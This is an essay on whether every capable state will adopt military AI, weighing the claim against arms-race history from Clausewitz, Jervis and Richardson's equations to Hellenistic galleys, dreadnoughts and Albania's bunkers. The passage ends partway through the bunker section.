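# Weapons taken to extremes, and the claim that every capable state will adopt military AI

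## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is machine-learning and related software used by armed forces, with uses ranging from intelligence analysis and planning to weapons that guide themselves. Many officials, researchers and journalists expect it to spread to every capable state, meaning every state with the money, skills, industry and organisation to field it. They often argue from history that states that feared attack have repeatedly taken a weapon or a defence far beyond what anyone first wanted, that their rivals have followed, and that AI seems to be next.

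The claim is that any state able to use AI in war will do so. People use the claim to mean different things, and how much evidence it needs depends heavily on the version.

### Who makes the claim

The Economist made the claim directly in a 2026 leader, which Infobae published in Spanish translation. It described software that can process information from a whole battlefield, pick out thousands of targets, rank them and match them to the available weapons. It argued that commanders will let such systems decide, at least up to a point, because armies that do not use AI will lose to armies that do. This is an argument from selection, so it doesn't require anyone to like the technology, only that armies without it are defeated. But "up to a point" is a large hedge, and the newspaper never said where the point lies. It also called for compulsory testing and for voluntary limits like those some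 states first accepted on cluster bombs and landmines, which would be odd advice if every military use of AI were inevitable.

An older version of the claim concerns only autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. The signatories warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Their reason was mostly cost. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need expensive and scarce materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce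 them, and sooner or later they would reach the black market.

People often drop the "if" when they repeat that sentence, but the signatories thought the race inevitable only once someone had started it. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and cited the agreements against chemical and biological weapons as proof that scientists and governments can stop such a race.

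At the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals adopted "Terminators" while American machines still only helped people, and the Terminators turned out to make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes the question in full. Work gave no answer. At the same event, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said he had in mind something closer to "Ironman", a machine that makes a person more powerful and leaves that person in control. A few months earlier, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, had said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks that come at machine speed. He had also guessed that authoritarian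 governments, which distrust their own people, would drift towards full automation, so the pressure he described in 2016 depended on a prediction about how rivals would behave.

The words "if badly" matter more in Work's question than the Terminators. The question was part of the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon programme to regain a technological lead through AI and autonomy. FORCE's *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy* recounts that the programme's planners defined machine intelligence as the ability to decide faster than people and at least as well. Work was asking about machines that decide faster but badly. If fast, poor decisions win battles, a state may feel forced to field systems that its own engineers distrust. If they lose battles, the state faces only the ordinary pressure to buy equipment that works. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's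 first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that what works on the battlefield will determine how militaries change, and that they seldom know what works until they fight.

### The four links in the argument

The argument from the history to the forecast has four steps, and each can fail even if the others hold. The steps are that fear pushes a technology to extremes, that rivals copy it, that capability is all they need to copy it, and that an arms race and proliferation follow.

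Fear leads states to adopt weapons through what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Scharre gives the example of poison gas. Worry about French work on gas helped spur Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War, and both armies ended up suffering more without either gaining a significant advantage. The US government describes military AI in similarly competitive terms. The US Department of War (2026) headed its January strategy memorandum with a call to accelerate American "military AI dominance", and GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a passage that describes the change as a race. This language is good evidence of how one government sees its position, but it does not show how far that government will go.

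Work's example of copying is blitzkrieg. Between the world wars everyone had radios and aircraft, but only the Germans combined them in this way. The other powers then became "fast followers", and by 1944 the Americans were using the method against the Germans. The example supports the claim, with two qualifications. The other powers adopted the method after seeing it succeed in war, and they copied a way of fighting, since they already had the machines.

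The step from "can" to "will" is the most doubtful of the four and the one that people least often spell out. It assumes that law, military habit, moral revulsion and doubts about usefulness never hold a capable state back for long. Both the 2015 letter and Work made the step look smaller by setting a low bar for capability. They pointed to the lack of any need for rare materials and to a commercial industry whose advances, Work said, would be "available to everybody". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) treats such wide availability as one of two possible futures. Military uses will spread quickly if they stay close to civilian ones, but early adopters will keep their lead if the important uses come out of defence laboratories or need more computing power than most states can afford. In Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, the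 spread of an innovation also depends on how much organisational change it requires, as well as on its price.

If "capable" includes "willing to rearrange the army", the claim is true by definition, because any state that held back from adopting military AI would count as not capable. To test the claim, one has to judge each state's capability beforehand, from its budget, industry, skills and past performance, and only then look at what it did.

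Universal adoption also does not imply an arms race. States everywhere adopted electricity and computers, and nobody calls that an arms race. Scharre rejects the term for military AI, mainly because scholars reserve it for abnormal growth in military spending. Proliferation, the spread of a weapon to more states or armed groups, follows more easily from adoption when the weapon is cheap and made of commercial parts. A small armed drone fits that description fairly well, but a national air-defence network hardly fits it.

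### What military AI covers

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "AI" as a catch-all term for computational techniques that solve problems that previously required human cognition. In armed forces, the term covers some very different things.

A decision-support system sorts data and proposes targets or plans, and a person gives the order. Project Maven, the American programme that Horowitz describes, began with the sorting, using algorithms to analyse drone video. The 2015 letter's example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The signatories excluded remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets. A cyber tool might be a learning program that detects an intruder in a military network and locks them out before an operator could react. Work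 had this case in mind when he exempted cyber defence from having to run at human speed. A staff officer might also paste forty patrol reports into a language model and ask for a one-page summary for the commander.

The definition of even the narrowest of these terms is disputed. Bruun and colleagues report that governments at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons cannot agree whether such a weapon must identify, select and engage targets, or only select and engage them. India, Japan and Singapore want all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, say that selection already includes identification. The choice of definition affects any count of adopters. Since at least the 1980s, navies have had air-defence systems that find and shoot down incoming missiles unaided once a crew switches them to automatic.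 On a broad definition, a number of states therefore adopted autonomous weapons before modern machine learning existed.

Sources disagree about the facts as well as the terms. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, states that Russia has fielded fully autonomous combat drones. It states that Russia has also fielded the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to dive into) that identifies targets without an operator. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned of the danger but had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, since a drone can identify a target by itself and still wait for a person to approve the attack.

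Armed forces mostly use AI for things other than weapons. Horowitz and Scharre both compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that improve many activities and take a long time to spread through each. Horowitz gives the example of image recognition. Tagging holiday photographs and searching drone footage are roughly the same task, since both involve finding and labelling things in pictures quickly. A government can decide not to own a single-purpose weapon such as a missile, but it can hardly refuse image recognition when its hospitals, shops and telephones rely on it.

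The comparison strengthens the claim by making some adoption nearly certain, because the software arrives with ordinary office equipment. But it also weakens the claim by making "adopts AI" about as informative as "adopts electricity". The main decision becomes how to use the technology, not whether to adopt it. A state may run its supply depots with AI and forbid a machine to choose whom to shoot. The comparison also has limits. The quadcopter in the 2015 letter is a weapon, however general its software, and governments can ban it as they have banned other weapons.

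Diplomats long discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons, but according to Bruun and colleagues they have given growing attention to all its other uses since 2023. The 2015 letter was about autonomous weapons, whereas The Economist's sentence about armies is about AI in general. Evidence that staff officers everywhere use language models is therefore relevant to The Economist's claim but barely relevant to the letter's.

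### Four grades of adoption

"Adoption" is as broad a term as "AI". It helps to grade adoption by how far a force has integrated the technology, and to note for each grade what would count against the claim that every capable state will reach it.

| Grade | What the state has done | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or testing | Paid for AI software or tried it in an office, laboratory or exercise | A capable state whose forces use none |
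| Fielding | Issued it to units for regular use | A capable state that runs trials for years and stops there |
| Using in combat | Relied on it in operations against an enemy | A capable state that goes to war and leaves its AI systems out of the fight |
| Reorganising the force | Changed units, training, tactics and command to suit it | A capable state that adds AI to its old routines and keeps the routines |

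The claim is close to trivial at the lowest grade of adoption, since a state would satisfy it by using one translation program in one ministry. Adoption at that level is too little to support a forecast about war.

The top grade, which requires a force to reorganise around the technology, is harder to reach. Horowitz recalls that the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but first thought of it as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships, and did not reorganise around it. The American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare by using it as a mobile airfield. The US government has set itself this harder standard for AI. According to the January memorandum, as quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications, an "AI-first" force must rethink its procedures and tactics as well as insert AI into existing ones. The U.S. Navy has also announced a strategy for an "AI-first"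 fleet. Both documents set out aims. Scharre notes that the F-35 fighter took 25 years from first conception to first operational deployment, although it went into production before its first test flight, so speed at one stage is weak evidence of how quickly the whole process will go.

Delegating the decision to kill to a machine is separate from the steps on this ladder. An army could rebuild its whole staff system around AI and still have an officer make every decision to fire, while a navy could let a computer defend a ship and change nothing else. The strongest version of the claim is that every capable state will delegate attacks on people, well beyond the local defence of ships and bases. It would be strong evidence against this version if a state faced a rival with faster autonomous weapons, kept people in charge of its own and did not suffer for it, or if the main military powers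 kept to a ban under pressure.

Such evidence may be hard to interpret. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* raises the possibility that in fast operations AI systems will come to shape how people understand a situation by default, even though no rule gives them that role. An officer would still give the order, but would base it on the software's account of events.

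All these versions also need a deadline, because without one no amount of restraint could disprove the claim that states "will adopt" military AI. Scharre expects swarms of cooperating drones to arrive over several decades, and on that timescale a state that abstains in 2026 doesn't refute the claim.

### Will, must and should

A forecast that states will adopt military AI differs from the claim that they must, and both differ from the claim that they should. Writers conflate them, usually by arguing that rivals will adopt it, so we must, and therefore we should.

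To say that states "must" adopt military AI is to say that a state which abstains will suffer serious harm, in the extreme case by losing a war. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI was fearing not having it. States do not always do what they must, as when armies clung to cavalry, and they sometimes adopt weapons they do not need, as with gas in 1915. Widespread adoption would therefore not prove that adoption was necessary. If a capable state abstained and suffered serious harm as a result, that would support the claim that states must adopt military AI but refute the claim that every capable state will.

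Evidence on whether states "must" adopt military AI has to come from fighting, and so far it is mixed. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with AI's help. The Economist's *The dangerous delusion of modern warfare* finds something like a stalemate in both Iran and Ukraine, although American and Israeli jets bombed Iran at will. Both are evidence against the idea that AI wins wars. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea that an army without AI loses to an army with it, because a campaign can hit its targets and still miss its political aim, and because AI helps to guide drones in Ukraine. A better test would be a war between two forces of similar wealth and training, only one of which had AI, but such wars are rare.

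Whether states should adopt military AI is a judgement about what is right and prudent, which counting adopters cannot settle. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) calls for a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. It cites Pope Leo XIV's warning that handing decisions over the use of force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified. Better accuracy would answer an objection about civilian casualties but not the Pope's, which applies even to a machine that never misses. Scharre argues instead that the United States should not refrain from adopting AI and should use its influence to make the competition safer. He also told Rodriguez that militaries "have choices" about how they use the technology, so one can accept most of the forecast and still think that whether to let machines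 make the decision to kill remains open.

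## How fear of attack pushes a weapon to extremes

The argument from history begins with the claim that fear of attack leads states to take a weapon further than any of them wanted. In *On War*, Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who had fought Napoleon, gave the classic account of why this might happen. He compared war to a wrestling match in which each man tries to throw the other, and argued that such a contest contains three "reciprocal actions", each leading in theory to an extreme.

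### Clausewitz's three extremes

Clausewitz described three reciprocal actions that push war to extremes. The first concerns force. If one side uses force without restraint while the other holds back, the unrestrained side wins, so the other must stop holding back too. The second concerns the aim. An enemy who can still fight may yet win and dictate terms, so each side must try to disarm the other completely. The third concerns effort. A state has to match its effort to the enemy's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treated as the product of the enemy's means and the strength of his will. The state can roughly count the means but can only guess at the will. It then raises its own means until it has the upper hand, the enemy does the same, and the process repeats. Clausewitz was writing about states at war, but the third action applies most easily to weapons built in peacetime.

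Clausewitz thought that real wars do not follow this logic. To reach the extreme, a war would have to begin with no connection to earlier events, consist of a single blow and produce a final result. But opponents already know much about each other, and they fight in stages because no country can use all its fortresses, people and allies at once. The loser often treats defeat as temporary harm that politics may repair. States therefore estimate how much effort they need from what they know of the enemy, and make less effort when their aims are smaller. Clausewitz added that defence is stronger than attack, which gives the weaker side a reason to wait.

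Clausewitz wrote that the reciprocal action can also reduce effort, because when one side leaves something undone out of weakness, the other has a real reason to limit its own efforts. But if everything depended on one blow, both sides would tend to prepare to the extreme, because neither could make up for an omission afterwards. So the largest build-ups should come where states fear a sudden and decisive attack. Nuclear weapons come much closer to making such an attack possible than any weapon Clausewitz knew. He also believed that people overestimate their opponents more often than they underestimate them, which he thought makes commanders hesitate in war. The same error gives states a reason to build more weapons in peacetime.

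### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the dilemma to the lack of any authority above groups that live side by side. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, none can comfortably stop gathering power.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that a householder who fears burglary can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

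Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum that sets out the reasoning in full. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, was considering railways to Seistan, a region near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a lot of money, but it would still be much better off than if Russia had built alone. Nicholson therefore concluded that Britain was better off building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Robert Work left out the same possibility when he asked what the United States would do if its rivals adopted "Terminators".

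How urgently a state needs to respond depends partly on what it would lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island and could deal with an aggressor late. Austria could not wait because it had strong neighbours on every side.

The response also depends on the weapons. Jervis distinguished four cases, based on whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, and whether other states can tell arms meant for attack from arms meant for defence.

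| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell offensive from defensive arms | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can often be secure together. Most periods of history fit here. |
| Others can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. Jervis offers only a hypothetical example. | Doubly stable: states can defend themselves without threatening anyone. Europe would have been here in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

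For arms races, Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, defence has the advantage. Each response is then smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the build-up settles down.

Europe before the First World War appears in two boxes of the table because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but Bismarck's quick, easy victories had convinced most leaders that attack would win, and they armed accordingly. Between the wars, Britain and France expected the defence to go on dominating, while the Germans looked for ways to overcome it. In 1978, Jervis could not say whether attack or defence had the advantage. The first studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that missiles costing $20,000 could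 stop tanks costing half a million, but later studies cast doubt on this.

Fear therefore depends on what leaders believe about a weapon, whether or not they are right. Much military AI belongs in the top row of the table, since a program that finds vehicles in drone footage is useful to both attackers and defenders, but it is harder to judge which column it belongs in.

### Richardson's equations

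Jervis's argument about shrinking responses already had a mathematical form. Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of two rival states has one equation for each:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

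Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are how fast those levels change. Fear leads the first state to add arms in proportion to its rival's arms, and *k* measures the strength of that fear. The burden of paying for its own arms, measured by *a*, slows it down. The last term, *g*, is a standing grievance that doesn't depend on either state's arms, and a negative *g* means goodwill. For the second state, *l*, *b* and *h* measure fear, burden and grievance respectively.

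Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The two states will settle at that point only if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two burdens exceeds the product of the two fears. One very fearful state therefore won't cause a runaway build-up if its rival is calm.

The effect of fear is easiest to see when the two states are identical. Let a = 1 and g = 10 for both. Without fear, each would hold 10 units of arms. With fear, each settles at g/(a − k). If k = 0.5, each answers the other's 10 units with 5 more, answers those 5 with 2.5, and so on, until both hold 20. If k = 0.9, the responses shrink much more slowly (9, then 8.1, then 7.29), and both end up with 100, ten times what either wanted for its own reasons. Less than doubling the level of fear has therefore increased arms fivefold. At k = 1, each state matches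 every addition in full and arms grow without limit. Above 1, the growth accelerates.

Goodwill doesn't always prevent this. If g = −10 and k = 1.1, two states that begin with fewer than 100 units each will disarm, but two that begin with more will arm without limit, although neither has any grievance. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. The notes also describe a variant in which each state reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, so that fear is multiplied by y − x. Arms always settle in that version. Identical states settle at 10 however strongly they react, because there is no gap to react to. Richardson rejected the variant as inadequate because arms races do occur, but that is a rather thin reason, since they might have some other cause.

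### The fit to spending before 1914

*The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) redefined x as threats minus cooperation, to account for trade, travel and correspondence between rivals. Richardson applied the model to two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. For simplicity, he assumed that both alliances were equally fearful and equally sensitive to cost, which let him add the two equations and work with the total defence spending of all four countries. If the model was right, a graph of the yearly rise in spending against the level of spending would be a straight line.

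The alliances' combined defence spending was £199.2 million in 1909, £204.8 million in 1910, £214.9 million in 1911, £238.7 million in 1912 and £289.0 million in 1913. Plotted against the total, the four yearly rises lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, which reaches zero at a total of about £195 million. Richardson took this threshold to be the amount of defence spending that the goodwill between the alliances could just offset. Spending was about £4 million above the threshold in 1909, and the excess roughly doubled every year to reach £94 million in 1913.

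According to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), Richardson was "incredulous" at how well the line fitted. The fit should be treated with caution, because the line has two adjustable numbers and passes through only four points, all from the same arms race. The data also leave out Britain, and therefore the Anglo-German competition in battleships. Adding the alliances together hides a difference between them. German and Austro-Hungarian spending rose by less than £2 million a year in 1910 and 1911 and then by nearly £29 million in 1913, whereas French and Russian spending climbed earlier and more steadily. The late German and Austro-Hungarian rise might have been a delayed reaction, or Germany might have had reasons of its own, and we can't tell which from the combined total.

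### Reaction or domestic causes

Military budgets can grow for reasons other than a rival. Arms manufacturers want orders, armed services want to expand, and officials often start from last year's budget and add to it. If this happens in two hostile countries at once, their spending will rise together even if neither reacts to the other. Both might also be reacting to a third country. Smith calls this an identification problem, because different explanations predict the same figures.

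Researchers have tried to separate these causes by estimating Richardson's equations from many years of spending and checking whether each state's arms respond to the other's. The previous year's spending is usually a very strong predictor of this year's, and the results are sensitive to the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other factors included. Smith warns that a researcher with so many choices can keep searching until the results confirm what he already believed. The estimates are also hard to interpret, because the a in the equation could stand for the pain of paying, the speed at which a state moves towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia. *The Richardson theory of ‘arms races’* begins with the more basic difficulty of deciding what the theory refers to. Richardson formulated it in terms of stocks of arms but tested it on annual budgets.

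Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan were a better case than most, because their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction. But that pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Smith also quotes Dieter Senghaas, who calls the whole scheme of action and reaction "highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas argues that histories of particular weapons show that domestic forces drive national armaments policy.

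Senghaas's conclusion is too strong for some cases. Before 1914 Britain had an explicit policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so it was openly reacting to its rivals. Jervis's four cases also suggest why the equations might fit one period and fail in another. He found it unsurprising that they suit the years before 1914, when governments believed attack had the advantage and so responded sharply to each other's budgets. If fear varies with beliefs about weapons, then k is not constant, and an equation that treats it as constant for several decades will probably fail even where states do react to each other. Failed tests are therefore weak evidence that states ignore their rivals. They do count against the idea that fear reliably produces a runaway build-up, but Richardson never claimed that it must, and he described his equations as "what people would do if they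 did not stop to think".

### What halts a build-up

Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, counted only three great arms races. Two had ended in world wars and the third was still going on. He thought three cases were too few for reliable statistics. Cost, physical limits, a countermeasure, obsolescence, an agreement or the collapse of a rival can stop a build-up without war.

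Cost is the only one of these with its own term in Richardson's original equations. It works through politics long before a state runs out of money. Between the world wars, for example, pressure to cut government spending helped lower defence budgets. By 1951 Richardson had added a term for "submissiveness", to allow for a state that is intimidated by its rival's arms and gives way.

Physical limits can stop a weapon from growing, but they usually don't end the rivalry. A battleship can't outgrow the docks and canals it uses, but a navy can still build more battleships. Countermeasures have a similar effect. Jervis quotes the historian John Nef on the fortresses of medieval Europe, which grew stronger faster than the means of destroying them until firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century. Attackers then had the advantage until the seventeenth century, when the defence regained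 much of its earlier strength. Both sides kept building throughout these centuries but changed what they built. A weapon becomes obsolete when something else does its job better, as the aircraft carrier did with the battleship, and spending then tends to move to the replacement.

An agreement can limit both sides if each can accept a force that is good for defence and poor for attack. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet could then defend its home waters but was too small to defeat the Americans far from them. Jervis considers this system successful, at least for a time. It suited two powers willing to let each other keep what they had, but by 1941 Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

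When a rival collapses, a state no longer fears it but keeps its other reasons to arm. In the example with k = 0.9, the state would cut its arms from 100 units to 10, the amount that its grievance alone would justify. If Senghaas is right and the pressure to arm comes mostly from a state's own armed services and factories, the cut should be much smaller. How far a state disarms after its rival collapses is therefore some evidence of how much of its build-up was a reaction to that rival.

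## Extremes of size and fortification

Galleys, battleships and concrete bunkers are among the most striking examples of weapons and defences taken too far. The three build-ups had different causes, and only one clearly involved rivals responding to each other for decades.

### Hellenistic war galleys

After Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, his generals divided his empire and fought over it. Many of the most valuable cities in the eastern Mediterranean were fortified ports, and a king who lost control of the sea could lose them to a rival's siege.

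The Greeks named their warships after the arrangement of the rowers. The trireme, or "three", had three levels of oars on each side and one man to an oar. Papalas (2012), in *CJ Online Review*, describes it as about 121 feet long and 19 feet wide, with 170 oarsmen and 30 men on deck. A fourth level of oars was impractical, so shipwrights built larger ships by putting more than one man on an oar. A "five" is usually interpreted as having five rowers in each vertical section of a side, perhaps two on each of the two upper oars and one on the lowest. Murray (2017), in *Hellenistic and Roman republican naval warfare technology*, places the growth from "threes" to "thirties" between roughly 400 and 250 BC.

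Some of this growth came from rivalry between kings. Demetrius, known as the Besieger, built "fifteens" and "sixteens", ships larger than anyone had seen. According to *Mark Antony's Last Throw* in the London Review of Books, an impromptu review of his fleet frightened his enemy Lysimachus out of attacking. Lysimachus then built a giant ship called the Lion-bearer out of pique, and an arms race followed. In Plutarch's milder account (*Life of Demetrius*, 20), Lysimachus asked to see the ships and siege engines and admired them, so envy may explain the Lion-bearer as well as fear does.

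The largest ship was the "forty" of Ptolemy IV of Egypt. Athenaeus, in *The Deipnosophists*, gives its length as 280 cubits (about 420 feet) and its crew as more than 4,000 rowers, 400 other sailors and at least 2,850 marines. It had over twenty times as many rowers as a trireme. The ship had two bows and two sterns, so it was probably a pair of hulls joined by a deck.

Athenaeus wrote about four centuries later and quoted a lost book by Callixeinus of Rhodes. Habe (2020), in *Floating Palace on the Nile*, trusts Callixeinus because he probably wrote at the end of the third century BC, when people still remembered the ship, and could have used royal records. But historians know nothing about his life, at least one dates him several decades later, and the official record he mentions concerns a royal procession. Plutarch, in *Life of Demetrius, 43*, gives the same length and almost the same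 crew, but this is weak confirmation because he may have relied on the same book. Archaeology is unlikely to help because, as Murray explains, ancient warships carried little ballast and did not usually sink when wrecked. The figure of 4,000 oarsmen may be right, but it probably rests on one writer's description and has not been confirmed.

In *The Age of Titans*, Murray (2011) argues that kings built the large galleys to attack and blockade harbours. A heavy ship could ram head-on, break through harbour defences and stop supplies from reaching a besieged city. It could also fire catapults at the city walls from close to shore. BMCR's review of the book (2012) reports Murray's conclusion that ramming mattered more than boarding, and that crews rarely used catapults against other ships. Scholars had long thought of these ships instead as floating platforms on which marines fought land battles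 at sea. Papalas finds Murray's case persuasive but points out that marines were already capturing ships by boarding at Salamis in 480 BC.

This explanation fits the medium-sized giant ships better than the largest ones. Murray thinks Ptolemy built the "forty" for show, perhaps to celebrate his victory over the Seleucid king Antiochus III at Raphia in 217 BC. Plutarch called it "merely for show" and hardly more mobile than a building, but he praised Demetrius's ships for their speed. Papalas suspects that such an expensive ship must have had a practical purpose, and guesses that it may have been meant to block the mouth of the Nile.

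The "forty" apparently never fought. The largest galleys known to have fought in battle were "tens". Growth stopped because the ships cost too much and the wars changed. Large galleys needed many smaller ones to protect them, and Rome, which defeated the Hellenistic kingdoms mainly on land, was content with "fours" and "fives". Mark Antony revived the big ships for his war against Octavian, probably to capture Italian ports. They were of little use at Actium in 31 BC, where he had to fight at sea.

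### From Dreadnought to Yamato

Britain imported much of its food, so an enemy that controlled the surrounding seas could have starved it. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and within a few years the British government saw it as its main naval threat.

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four guns of that size. It displaced about 21,000 tons fully loaded, and its side armour was up to 11 inches thick. Its steam turbines made it faster than older battleships. The design reduced the value of every earlier battleship, including Britain's own, so rivals could compete with Britain from a more equal start.

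Bigger guns then led to bigger ships. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, so a modest increase in calibre produces a much heavier blow. The other side needs thicker armour to survive it, and the extra weight requires a larger hull and more powerful engines. By 1915 Britain had ships of about 33,000 tons with 15-inch guns and 13 inches of armour.

British fears of German shipbuilding made the naval race worse than the facts warranted. In 1909 the British government planned to order four dreadnoughts, but it ordered eight after a public scare that Germany was secretly speeding up its own construction. Germany then completed far fewer ships than the alarmists had predicted. From 1912 it gave priority to its army, which faced France and Russia, and the naval race slowed before the war began.

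By August 1914, less than eight years after the first dreadnought entered service, fourteen states had built, bought or ordered at least one. Britain, Germany, the United States, France, Russia, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Japan and Spain built them at home, Spain with British help. Brazil, Argentina, Chile, the Ottoman Empire and Greece ordered them abroad.

A British yard laid down Brazil's first dreadnought in April 1907, three months before Germany laid down its own first. Argentina responded by ordering two from American yards, and Chile ordered two from Britain. None of the three countries could have built such a ship, and none faced a threat like the one Britain saw in Germany. They feared one another to some extent, but they also wanted dreadnoughts so that they would be taken seriously as powers.

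Buying dreadnoughts did not give these states full control of them. Brazil lost control of its two for several days in November 1910, within a year of receiving them. Their sailors mutinied, trained the guns on Rio de Janeiro and demanded an end to flogging, which the navy had kept even as it bought the most modern ships in the world. Buyers also depended on the country building their ships. When war began in 1914, Britain seized two nearly finished Ottoman dreadnoughts, one of which Brazil had first ordered, and later bought the more nearly finished of the two being built for Chile. Not every state with money bought dreadnoughts. The Netherlands and Sweden, both richer per head than Brazil, had none in 1914.

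The British and German battle fleets met in full strength only once, at Jutland in 1916. Neither side lost a dreadnought battleship, although four of the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers sank. The British fleet was still useful because it kept the German fleet in port most of the time and protected the blockade. *Dreadnought* itself missed the battle, and its one notable success was ramming and sinking a submarine.

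After the war the United States and Japan began even larger programmes, and British and Japanese designers drew up ships with 18-inch guns. By 1921 nearly a third of Japan's national budget was going to the navy. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most of this. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also limited any new one to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and capped each navy's total tonnage. The treaty allowed the United States and Japan to convert some of their unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. They built four large carriers this way, so the treaty helped to produce the type of ship that later replaced the battleship.

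Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936 and laid down *Yamato* the following year. Japan could not match the United States in numbers, so it tried to build ships that no American battleship could fight on equal terms. Japanese planners expected the Panama Canal to limit the size of American battleships, because a ship with 18-inch guns would be too wide for the locks. *Yamato* displaced about 72,000 tons fully loaded and had nine 18.1-inch guns and side armour 16 inches thick. Its heaviest shells weighed nearly four times as much as *Dreadnought*'s.

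The reasoning made sense if battleships would still decide naval wars. But *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941, six days after Japanese aircraft sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* at sea. *Yamato* fired its main guns at enemy ships in only one battle, in October 1944. In April 1945 American carrier aircraft sank it as it sailed for Okinawa. About 3,000 of its crew died, while the attackers lost ten aircraft and about a dozen men. Aircraft ended the growth of battleships, which cost and international agreement had each only slowed for a time.

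### Albania's bunkers

Enver Hoxha, who ruled communist Albania from 1944 until his death in 1985, expected attack from almost every direction. Italy had invaded in 1939. Hoxha later broke with Yugoslavia, which he accused of planning to absorb Albania, and then with the Soviet Union. He withdrew Albania from the Warsaw Pact in 1968 after the pact invaded Czechoslovakia, and he broke with China in the 1970s. Albania remained formally at war with Greece until 1987. Hoxha planned for a two-front war in which up to eleven enemy airborne divisions might land at once.

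He responded by fortifying the whole country. The programme began in 1967, before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and continued until 1986. The most common bunker was a concrete dome three metres across with room for one or two people. Larger command bunkers weighed 350 to 400 tons, and their crews were supposed to communicate with the small bunkers by visual signals.

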